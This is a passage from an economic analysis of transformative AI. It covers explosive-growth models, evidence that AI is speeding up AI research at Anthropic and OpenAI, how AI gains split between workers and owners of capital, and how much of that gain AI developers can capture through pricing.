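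In either case the gain happens only once. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 10 tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model that rate is 0.5% a year, slower than growth today.

They run their full model, which lets automation spread, in two versions. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, their estimate for US private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they do in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

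The measure of feedback, which corresponds to λk ÷ β, is 0.95 in the first version, where growth is steady, and 2.06 in the second, where growth is explosive. A simplified calculation with the second value reaches infinity in about 23 years, but the full model takes about 40, because machines must first take over nearly all the bottleneck tasks.

The historical numbers behind this are less reliable than the formula. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

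Bottlenecks also affect research. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise Benjamin Jones's argument that even unlimited intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that they do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti find something similar in their faster version. The two teams disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks, and data from a period when machines took over tasks slowly can't settle that.

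### Why research adds so little by 2030

In the three scenarios for 2030, faster research adds well under 1% to productivity. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP in the model, so AI increases it only by making the economy larger. A 5% larger economy spends 5% more on research, which raises productivity growth from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%.

Even in the extreme scenario, research input is only about a third higher by 2030. With λ ÷ β at 0.35, that would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10% larger, but most of the increase would take decades, so the stock is only 0.6% larger by 2030.

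Korinek and colleagues call the result a likely lower bound because their model leaves out the second loop. In their model, new ideas make people more productive at everything they do but don't improve AI. The effects of AI improving AI are already part of the assumed inputs, particularly the saving on each instance, so someone who expects automated research to succeed should raise those inputs. Adding a separate bonus for self-improving AI to the extreme scenario could count the same progress twice.

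### What METR's evidence shows about the research loop

The best public evidence on the second loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

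Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

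The estimate of 1.9 drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blog *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and the 80% figure refers to the current acceleration.

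A second set of data, from OpenAI, tracks pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This is weaker evidence that AI is accelerating research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years' worth of ordinary human research all at once. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader capability indices show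 no matching break. METR's tentative explanation for this gap, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

METR's findings cover the current growth rate of A for AI software and how much AI has added to R. They don't include λ ÷ β, which determines whether growth explodes. If λ ÷ β is below 1, a large increase in research input still speeds up progress at first, but the effect fades as ideas become harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One doubling isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. Researchers would need several more years of data, with the growth in chips and staff subtracted,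 to see whether progress keeps speeding up as the models improve.

The volume of code is an even less reliable guide. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up. If each project needs both, even instant coding can only double the number of projects they finish. They might write far more than twice as much code, but the extra code would add little to progress. Thomas Kwa of METR has compared the growth in Anthropic's code with the growth in its research progress, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

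The data also don't establish the value of σ or how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of the economy. A company's software could improve explosively while world output continued to grow modestly.

### Whether one firm's lead would compound or leak

GATE can't show how much of the gains from explosive growth one firm would keep, because the model has a single planner running the whole economy and no competing developers. The idea-production equation gives a rough answer if each developer builds only on its own ideas. If a rival follows the leader's path six months behind, the leader's percentage lead stays constant when growth is steady and shrinks when progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

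With explosive growth, a six-month lead gives a growing advantage in capability. On a simple path that reaches infinity in four years, a leader six months ahead has 12.5% more capability than its rival at the start, 50% more with a year to go, and seven times as much with a month to go. If the leader also earned more, it could spend more on chips and pull further ahead, in addition to any advantage from economies of scale.

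Leaks work against this, because a rival that learns the leader's methods doesn't have to rediscover them. GATE has an optional setting for research whose benefits go partly to people who did not fund it. The companies evidently think such knowledge is valuable. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's report removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledging that publishing the company's loss data gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. OpenAI published the data anyway, but knowing how well a rival is doing is less useful than knowing its methods.

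Leads in AI have not lasted so far. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI moved ahead after its speed-up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own speed-up about a year later. But AI was doing little of the research in 2024, so this is weak evidence about how long a lead would last once research is automated. If AI progress doubles in speed again and rivals still take a year to catch up, the leader will be ahead by twice as much progress as before.

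Explosive growth would mostly change how quickly a firm could reach the windfall threshold. In the earlier example, a developer that kept 4% of the gain from AI needed that gain to reach about $43 trillion a year. If world output grew by 30% a year, it would rise by that much in little over a year, although part of the rise would only cover the cost of new machines. Leaks that cut the developer's share to 1% or less would still rule out a windfall.

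## Dividing the gain between workers and owners of capital

Workers and owners of capital together receive almost everything AI adds to output, and in most economic models of AI, capital's share rises. A larger capital share would not by itself bring AI companies a windfall, because they own very little of the world's capital.

### Why automation lowers the labour share

Suppose a group of law firms pays people $10 million a year to review contracts, and AI can do the same work for $9.5 million. Once the firms switch, workers lose the full $10 million in wages. The owners of the chips, data centres and other equipment receive $9.5 million, and if the law firms compete for clients, the clients get the remaining $0.5 million through lower fees.

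If AI did the work for $3 million instead, workers would still lose $10 million in wages, but clients would save $7 million and could spend it on other things, including things that people make. Automation that is barely cheaper than workers is therefore a greater threat to them as a group than automation that is much cheaper. Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call the barely cheaper kind "so-so technologies".

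AI that helps a lawyer review contracts faster leaves the task, and the pay for it, with the lawyer. An estimate of the labour share therefore needs to separate work that AI does alone from work it does with a person. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI works alone in 50% of its uses in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. At present, automation appears to account for about half of the use of Claude's chat service and about three quarters of the use by businesses and programmers who connect Claude to their own software.

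New tasks for people offset some of the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the United States appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario uses the more recent rate, with one new task for every two that AI automates. The substantial scenario has one for every four, and the extreme scenario has none.

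Workers also gain from higher spending on tasks that machines can't do. Once contract review becomes cheap, clients spend less on it in total, so a larger share of their money goes to work that still needs a person, such as appearing in court.

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all work and does three quarters of that alone. Wages are 60% of income, so automation moves 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.75, or 5.4% of income, from workers to capital. New tasks return a quarter of this to workers, about 1.4 points. Higher spending on human tasks returns another 1.2 points, or 5.4 × 0.45 × (1 − 0.5), where 0.45 is the saving and 0.5 is the elasticity of substitution. Capital also becomes more expensive, which lowers the labour share by about 0.9 points. In total, the labour share falls by about 3.7 points, close to the 3.9-point fall in the full solution, from 60% to 56.1%.

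### How easily the economy can add capital

When AI takes over work, companies want more machines. What happens to wages depends on whether investors supply those machines at the usual return or demand a higher one. In a competitive economy, any saving from AI has to reach someone as higher pay or as a higher price for the use of capital:

productivity gain ≈ labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the price of capital.

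If investors will fund any number of machines at the ordinary return, the price of capital does not rise and workers receive the whole gain through higher wages. This is the standard long-run assumption, because companies can always build more machines. Under this assumption, the average wage in the substantial scenario would be 5.6% higher than without AI.

By 2030, however, companies may not have had time to build enough capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of capital increases its supply by 3%. On that assumption, the price of capital in the substantial scenario is 4.6% higher by 2030. Owners of capital then receive about three fifths of the productivity gain, and the average wage rises by only about 2%. Each further 1% rise in the price of capital lowers wages by roughly two thirds of 1%.

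| Extra capital when its price rises by 1% | Average wage, substantial | Labour share, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labour share, extreme | Net return on capital, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | 55.1% | −9.2% | 41.2% | 10.3% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +2.1% | 56.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% | 8.3% |
| 6% | +3.7% | 56.5% | +18.3% | 46.9% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | 57.0% | +30.1% | 49.1% | 6.5% |

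The wage figures compare 2030 with the path without AI, on which the net return is 6.5%. The labour share falls even with unlimited capital, the case in which wages are highest. In the extreme scenario, workers earn 30% more but their share still drops to 49.1%, because the economy has 82% more capital and each dollar of it earns the same return as before. Wages can therefore rise a lot while the labour share falls, so workers could not tell from a forecast of the share alone how their wages would change.

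Korinek and colleagues set their main assumption at half the long-run value in the study they base it on, but this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that much of the new capital will be compute, which companies can finance in a world market and build in a year or two. This argument is reasonable for chips, but probably optimistic for power stations and grid connections.

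The model also omits a link between growth and returns. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so investors may demand a return of more than 8.3% in an economy growing by 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that including this link could raise the return substantially. If so, the model's estimate of a 9.7% wage gain in the extreme scenario is too high.

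### Who gains and who loses by 2030

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

All rows except the first compare 2030 with the path without AI. In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share is a quarter smaller but the economy is a third larger. Owners of capital receive almost all of the increase in GDP.

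A large amount of pay shifts from some workers to others, which the total does not show. Management, professional, sales and office workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI and hold 21.5% fewer jobs than in mid-2026, so their combined pay is 31% lower. Electricians, carers and others whose work AI does not affect gain nearly as much as these workers lose, because their labour is now relatively scarce.

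The 11.5% fall depends heavily on how quickly employers cut pay. If wages adjust at once, cognitive workers' pay falls by 42% and only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If wages adjust very slowly, their pay ends up 2.8% higher but their unemployment rate reaches 24%. Their total pay varies less, falling by about 43% in the first case and 26% in the second, so it is a better measure of their loss.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. The transfer would be about $4 trillion a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. The researchers know of no precedent for a transfer this large in response to new technology. When competition from Chinese imports cost some American regions many jobs, most of those who lost out received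 no such compensation.

Workers can also lose as a group. In one variant, AI is as capable, as widely used and as cheap as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks. Displaced workers have as much trouble changing occupation as in the extreme scenario, and capital is scarce (the table's 1% case). GDP still rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by about 7%, a loss equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI.

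Keeping cognitive workers' income unchanged would then take 84% of the rise in GDP, compared with just over a third in the extreme scenario. A moderate AI boom could therefore make compensating workers much harder than an extreme one would. Korinek and colleagues offer the variant as an example of a so-so technology, but AI saves the same 36% on each instance as in the substantial scenario. Workers lose because AI replaces more of them while capital is scarce.

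### If human work stops being essential

The scenarios stop in 2030, when many tasks still need a person. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) look further ahead in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, output needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI software can supply the thinking. They ask how the shares of income going to physical capital, people and AI software change as AI keeps improving faster than people do.

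| Role of AI | People's share in the long run | AI software's share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that people use | Stays above zero | Tends to zero | Stays below 100% |
| Does some essential tasks alone | Stays above zero | Tends to zero | Stays below 100% |
| Does every essential task alone | Tends to zero | Tends to zero | Tends to 100% |

While people are the bottleneck, spending on their tasks supports wages. Once AI can do everything, chips and robots become the bottleneck. The software's share also goes to zero, because its owners can copy it onto any available hardware and it is no longer scarce. Growiec and colleagues think the software's share could rise sharply for a time before hardware becomes the constraint. That period would matter a great deal to an AI developer, but the model gives no estimate of how long it would last.

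Total pay can rise even if the labour share falls close to zero. If the share fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, total pay would double. But when machines can do all of people's work, the cost of running them limits wages, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. While chips are scarce and have many other valuable uses, running that machine might cost more than a present-day salary. The limit would fall as chips and energy became cheaper.

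The standard result that the whole gain goes to wages in the long run holds when people are still necessary for something, because more machines then make human work scarcer and more valuable. If machines can replace people in every task, building more of them only increases the competition workers face.

Trammell and Patel's 2025 essay, as Growiec and colleagues describe it, applies this reasoning to inequality. If wages shrink to a tiny part of income, income will be distributed much as capital is, and so far more unequally than it is now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Trammell and Patel argue that taxing capital may be the only way to reduce inequality after widespread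 automation.

The weak point in the argument that labour's share of income could vanish is the assumption that no essential task will still need a person. Under Jones and Tonetti's bottleneck argument, even a few such tasks could take a large part of spending if everything else were nearly free. Growiec and colleagues discuss "universal basic capital", in which everyone would hold a stake in the capital stock that they could not sell. This would make ownership more equal even if labour's share vanished. A tax on capital might fail unless countries cooperate, because owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move.

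This disagreement makes little difference to an estimate that ends in 2030, because physical work is very unlikely to be fully automated by then. It matters much more for later dates. Under full automation, owners of chips and robots would eventually receive nearly all income, while a company that owned only the software might receive hardly any.

### The record-low labour share in the United States

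Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The annual share is on track to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929. The share could have fallen without any drop in pay, because profits were growing much faster. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that corporate earnings rose by 23% in a year while GDP in current dollars rose by 6%.

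The 49.6% figure is not comparable with the scenarios because it counts what employees receive but not what self-employed people earn from their own work. Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional 60%, so a direct comparison would suggest that the United States had already gone more than two thirds of the way to the extreme scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a third measure, which is also at a record low.

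Most of the decline in US labour's share of income happened before AI could have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share falling from 66.2% of nonfarm business income at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, which was more than a decade before companies began using chatbots at work.

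AI also does too little work so far to explain much of the fall in labor's share of income. It does an estimated 1.4% of the economy's work. Even if it did 90% of that work alone and created no new tasks, it would have moved only about 0.8% of income from wages to capital. Under the modest scenario's assumptions, the figure is 0.2%.

Economists who follow the data mostly agree that AI has had little effect so far. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI", according to IANS's *US* (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said that the productivity gains so far predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). But Barr did see signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors, so it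 may already be having a small effect.

AI may also have lowered the labour share through the investment boom. Nvidia's worldwide profit now equals about 0.8% of US GDP. This is capital income from AI, but it comes from selling equipment to companies that hope to automate work later. That profit would fall if they stopped buying, even if AI kept replacing workers.

### How little of the capital income reaches a developer

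Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition, so the price of every task equals what it costs to supply, and no AI company can charge more. Nearly all output goes to wages and to the ordinary or scarcity return on capital. The model also treats capital as a single good, so when AI makes capital scarce, the owner of a warehouse earns the same higher return as the owner of a data centre.

In the extreme scenario, US capital income is about $10.9 trillion a year higher than it would be without AI, but AI companies' profit would be much smaller. About $7.5 trillion covers wear and the ordinary return on the additional capital. The other $3.4 trillion is the extra return from scarcity, which all owners of capital share. Even if all the additional capital were AI equipment, it would make up only 36% of the capital stock, and its owners would receive about $1.2 trillion of the scarcity return.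 Chip owners, cloud companies and developers would divide that amount, which would shrink as companies built more capacity.

A firm could still pass the windfall threshold under competition if it owned enough capital. At a net return of 8.3%, the threshold profit of $1.28 trillion would require about $15 trillion of capital, or about a twelfth of all US capital in that scenario. That profit would equal 29% of current US corporate earnings, which ran at an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026.

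The capital share therefore can't be used as the capture rate in the windfall calculation. A capital share of 55% does not mean that AI sellers keep 55% of the gain, and they could keep a large part of it while the national capital share hardly changed. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Barr thinks the outcome depends largely on whether AI companies keep competing until the technology becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity". If they do, a developer will earn about what other owners of scarce capital earn. To earn more, it would have to charge more than its AI costs to supply.

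## Estimating what an AI developer can charge

Suppose a law firm pays people $100 to review a contract, and an AI can do an equally good review at a cost of $10. Each AI review then creates a gain of $90. The price determines how the buyer and seller split that gain, and it depends mostly on the buyer's alternatives.

If only one company has such an AI, the law firm's alternative is to pay a person $100, so the company can charge just under $100 and keep nearly the whole gain. If a second company enters with an AI that costs $30 a review to run, it loses money at any price below $30. The first company can then win every order by charging slightly less than $30, which leaves it about $20 after its own $10 cost. If the rival's AI also costs $10 but makes mistakes that cost the law firm $15 to fix, the first company can charge up to $25. When many companies can produce equally good reviews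 for $10 each, they undercut one another until the price is about $10.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per review | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $100 | $90 | 100% |
| Two, with the rival's cost at $30 | $30 | $20 | 22% |
| Two, with the rival's cost at $12 | $12 | $2 | 2% |
| Many, all with a cost of $10 | $10 | $0 | 0% |

The last column is the capture rate, the fraction of the gain that sellers keep as profit:

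capture rate = (price − cost) ÷ (value to the buyer − cost).

For the whole economy, the capture rate is total profit as a fraction of total gain. The seller's AI is the same in every row, yet the seller's capture rate falls from 100% to zero. Forecasts of how good AI will become are therefore little help in estimating the capture rate unless they also cover the second-best AI.

The $10 has to include a share of what it cost to train the model. If the price fell to just the cost of running the model, no seller would recover its training costs, which is one reason there may be few sellers.

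### Why widespread adoption lowers the ceiling

People would probably charge less than $100 for the work after AI had taken it over, which limits what an AI developer can charge. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows that when a whole industry adopts AI, the people it displaces crowd into other jobs and their wages fall. Suppose they would then review a contract for $70. A law firm could hire them at that price instead of using AI, so even a lone seller of AI can't charge more than $70. The seller keeps $60 of the original $90, a capture rate of two thirds.

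Athey and Scott Morton model AI as an input that a small country imports. Firms in one sector can use it to replace all their less-skilled workers, though they still need some skilled ones. The other sector employs everyone else. A foreign monopolist supplies the AI and takes the profit abroad. They think the model also approximates a country with its own AI companies, if those companies' profits do not circulate widely at home.

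The monopolist can charge a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee that a firm pays to use the AI at all. A price per million tokens is a usage fee, and an annual licence is an access fee. Firms adopt AI only if none of them could do better by going back to human workers at the new, lower wages. This sets a limit:

highest usage fee = cost by hand × (F ÷ (F + access fee))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − cost of the human work that remains.

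F is a firm's other fixed costs, and σ here measures how readily customers switch between the firms' products. Suppose σ is 3, a review costs $70 by hand, and each AI review still needs $5 of a lawyer's time. With no access fee, the usage fee can be as high as $65. With an access fee of three times F, the part in brackets is a quarter, its square root is a half, and the highest usage fee is $30.

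If a government capped the usage fee at $30, the monopolist could therefore add an access fee of up to three times F, and firms would still adopt the AI. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators need to control both fees. Estimates of a developer's profit also have to include both, because a developer that charges a low price per token can still sell expensive licences and require minimum spending commitments.

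Displaced workers can lose twice in this model. First, a paralegal who used to review contracts has to take a worse-paid job. If the AI company then raises its fee from $20 to $60, the old job doesn't come back, because a person would still cost more, at $70. But legal services become more expensive, fewer firms can afford to operate, and more of the country's income goes abroad, so the paralegal's wage buys even less. By contrast, economists usually expect a higher price for a labour-saving technology to protect the workers it replaces.

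The second loss depends on two conditions. First, displaced workers must be fairly good substitutes for the skilled workers in their new sector. If the two groups work in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI fee can raise the displaced workers' pay by sending more skilled workers into that sector. Second, firms must use AI for all of a task or none of it. In practice they use it for some instances and not others, so a higher fee would probably return some work to people. The model shows how a monopolist could set its fees, but it doesn't estimate the capture rate.

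### What a socially minded firm would give up

Several AI companies state that they want to benefit society as well as their investors. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what prices a monopolist with such aims would set. (Restrepo is on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) They start from Lerner's rule, which gives the price that maximises profit:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε.

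ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A firm with other aims multiplies the right-hand side by a number that reflects them. Wanting people to have wide access to AI lowers this number, and wanting to protect workers' wages raises it.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 US occupations. They imagine an AI that does each occupation's work at half the cost of people. In their calculation, total demand for the work has an elasticity of 3, and 4% of the remaining workers leave the occupation each year. The markups below are percentages added to cost.

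| What the firm cares about | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above 32% | 50% |
| All three, AI replaces low-paid work | 33% | 20% |
| All three, AI replaces high-paid work | 15% | 20% |

The profit-maximising firm's markup rises over time because the people who compete with its AI gradually leave the market. If the work used to cost $100 and doing it with AI costs the firm $50, the firm charges about $66 at launch and $75 in the long run.

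The firm in the second row counts $2 of benefit to the economy as equal to $1 of profit. Lehr and Restrepo's equations imply that it earns about 18% less than the profit-maximising firm at launch and 22% less in the long run. The difference is fairly small because its lower long-run price nearly doubles its sales. A social mission of this strength would therefore reduce a windfall by about a fifth, though the weights are only assumptions about what such a firm might want.

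Their equations also give long-run capture rates, if buyers' savings are measured against the old $100 wage. The profit-maximising monopolist captures about 60% of the gain and the socially minded one about 34%. One equally good rival would lower the price by the same amount as the social mission, if each firm chose how much AI to supply and let the market set the price. With five such firms, the markup would be 7% and the capture rate about 16%.

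In the contract example, equal sellers captured nothing because they competed on price and each could serve every customer. When chips are scarce, a company that cuts its price can't serve all of its rivals' customers, so some profit remains. A shortage of computing power could therefore keep the capture rate well above zero even with several equally good developers.

The elasticity of 3 matters even more, because it is why Lehr and Restrepo's monopolist charges only $75 for work that used to cost $100 when people did it. The same rule would price the contract review that costs $10 at just $15, but it assumes that the number of reviews would then rise almost 300-fold, which is far more than anyone needs. With an elasticity of 1 or less, a higher price always brings in more profit, so a lone seller charges as much as the human alternative allows. Korinek and colleagues' elasticity of 0.5 between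 tasks would have this effect. Demand for software may well be elastic, since people could find uses for far more of it, but demand for tax returns probably isn't.

### What innovators kept in the past

Estimates of the capture rate for AI usually rely on a historical figure from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the benefit of their innovations. Dividing today's AI profits by today's gain does not give a usable rate, because much of the profit comes from customers buying chips for gains they expect later.

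*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the work, gives the exact figure as 2.2% for US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. In the contract example, 2.2% of the gain is $2, so a typical innovator would have charged $12 for the review.

Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from innovation producers keep as profit rather than pass on through lower prices, counting only profit above the normal return to investment and risk. He estimated that innovators capture 7% of the gain in the first year, and that their profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire, competitors imitate them and better products appear. An innovation worth $100 a year to society would earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while the public keeps receiving nearly the full benefit. Over the innovation's lifetime,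 the inventor's share comes to 2.2% of the total gain if each year counts for about 9% less than the one before.

The result fits what American companies earned. NBER reports that non-financial corporations earned an average after-tax profit rate of 5.9% over 40 years. That was very close to their cost of capital, which left little room for large profits from innovation.

Nordhaus's 2.2% capture rate is too low for estimating a single year's returns when the gain from AI is growing fast. Suppose the gain doubles every year. Half of it then comes from the newest improvements, on which innovators keep 7%, a quarter comes from the previous year's, on which they keep 5.6%, and so on. The average is almost 6%, so Nordhaus's own estimates imply a capture rate nearly three times as high as 2.2% while that growth lasts.

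There are good reasons to expect AI companies to do no better than this. Information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and NBER reports some evidence that innovators in computing and the internet kept even less than those in older industries. Investors in the dot-com boom seem to have expected companies to keep much more. In Nordhaus's example, the rise of about $6 trillion in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the gains from their innovations. His historical estimates would have justified a rise of only $400 billion.

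AI models also lose customers quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They found that a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% in its first year. Newer models from other companies take about four fifths of the lost share.

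The 96% and Nordhaus's 20% are not comparable, because the first refers to a share of a growing market and the second to an amount of profit. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year had lost only about 8% of its revenue in dollars. By then, the developer had usually released a successor too. A better comparison is the rate at which the company's lead in capability shrinks, which Zhang and colleagues put at about 40% to 50% a year after a successful release. If AI profits eroded that fast and the first-year share stayed at 7%, the lifetime figure would fall from 2.2% to about 1.2%. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and the data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts.

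The main argument for a higher capture rate is that AI developers could keep a larger first-year share. Nordhaus's 7% is an average over very different industries. Nobody can own an improvement in weather forecasting, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large fraction of the benefit. An AI developer has no comparable patent, but it can run its model on its own servers and keep the model and training methods secret. Few companies can afford to compete at the same scale. A developer can also sell a general model for thousands of kinds of work at once and charge different customers different prices. If the first-year share were 50%, the lifetime share would be about 16%, even with profits eroding by 20% a year.

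The argument from secrecy is the weakest of these, because rivals have repeatedly matched the leading models without access to them. Nordhaus's estimates are a reasonable starting point for AI that several companies can supply, but they would be badly wrong for a developer that stayed far ahead.

### What has happened to AI prices

Prices for a given level of capability have fallen fast, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and found a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhang and colleagues, who give heavily used models more weight, found a fall of 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median list price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and less than $0.50 three years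 later, but this comparison does not hold quality constant.

Companies have hardly cut the prices of existing models. In Zhu's data, the same model's list price fell by only 7% a year. Capability became cheaper in steps, as new models arrived that could do more for a similar price. All of this decline happened in 2025, with none between January and July 2026. Half a year is too short to show that the decline has ended, but a forecast that extends the 2025 rate needs some justification.

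A lower price per token may not lower the price of a completed task, because newer models often use more tokens. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen at constant quality, though the data covered few models. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Costs have fallen along with prices, so profit margins may not be shrinking. But lower prices still limit the capture rate, which can't exceed the price divided by what the work is worth to the buyer. If a contract review worth $100 sells for $5, sellers capture at most 5% of the gain, even if the AI costs nothing to run. As old capabilities get cheaper, large profits have to come increasingly from work that only the newest models can do.

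Customers pay for the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running models at the frontier of performance rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, while the price of a given level of performance fell. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports that companies with critical work keep using expensive models, while hobbyists and developers with large volumes of routine work move to cheap ones. Overall demand responds only weakly to price.

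Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable has about 15 times the market share, while a 1% higher price is associated with only about a 0.7% lower share. Taken literally, these figures imply that buyers would pay some 50 times as much for one standard deviation of capability. That is hard to believe, and if buyers were so insensitive to price, a seller could increase its profit just by charging more. More expensive models probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

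The premium sellers charge is much smaller, and it has been shrinking. Zhu's main estimates imply that a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the first 13-month period and 1.6 times as much in the last. Without accounting for measurement error in capability, the estimates fall from 3.5 times to 1.9. Buyers may value the best model as highly as ever, but the second-best has become a good enough alternative to hold down the best model's price.

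A single capture rate for all of AI is therefore an average of two different markets. Suppose 80% of the gain comes from work that several models do well, where sellers keep 3%, and 20% comes from work that only the best model can do, where they keep 35%. The overall capture rate is then about 9%. If work that only the best model can do made up half of the gain, the overall rate would be 19%, close to the 20% in the example at the start. A slowdown in AI progress would move work from the second group to the first as rivals caught up, so sellers' profits could fall while the gain from AI was still growing.

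## Judging how many developers will share the market

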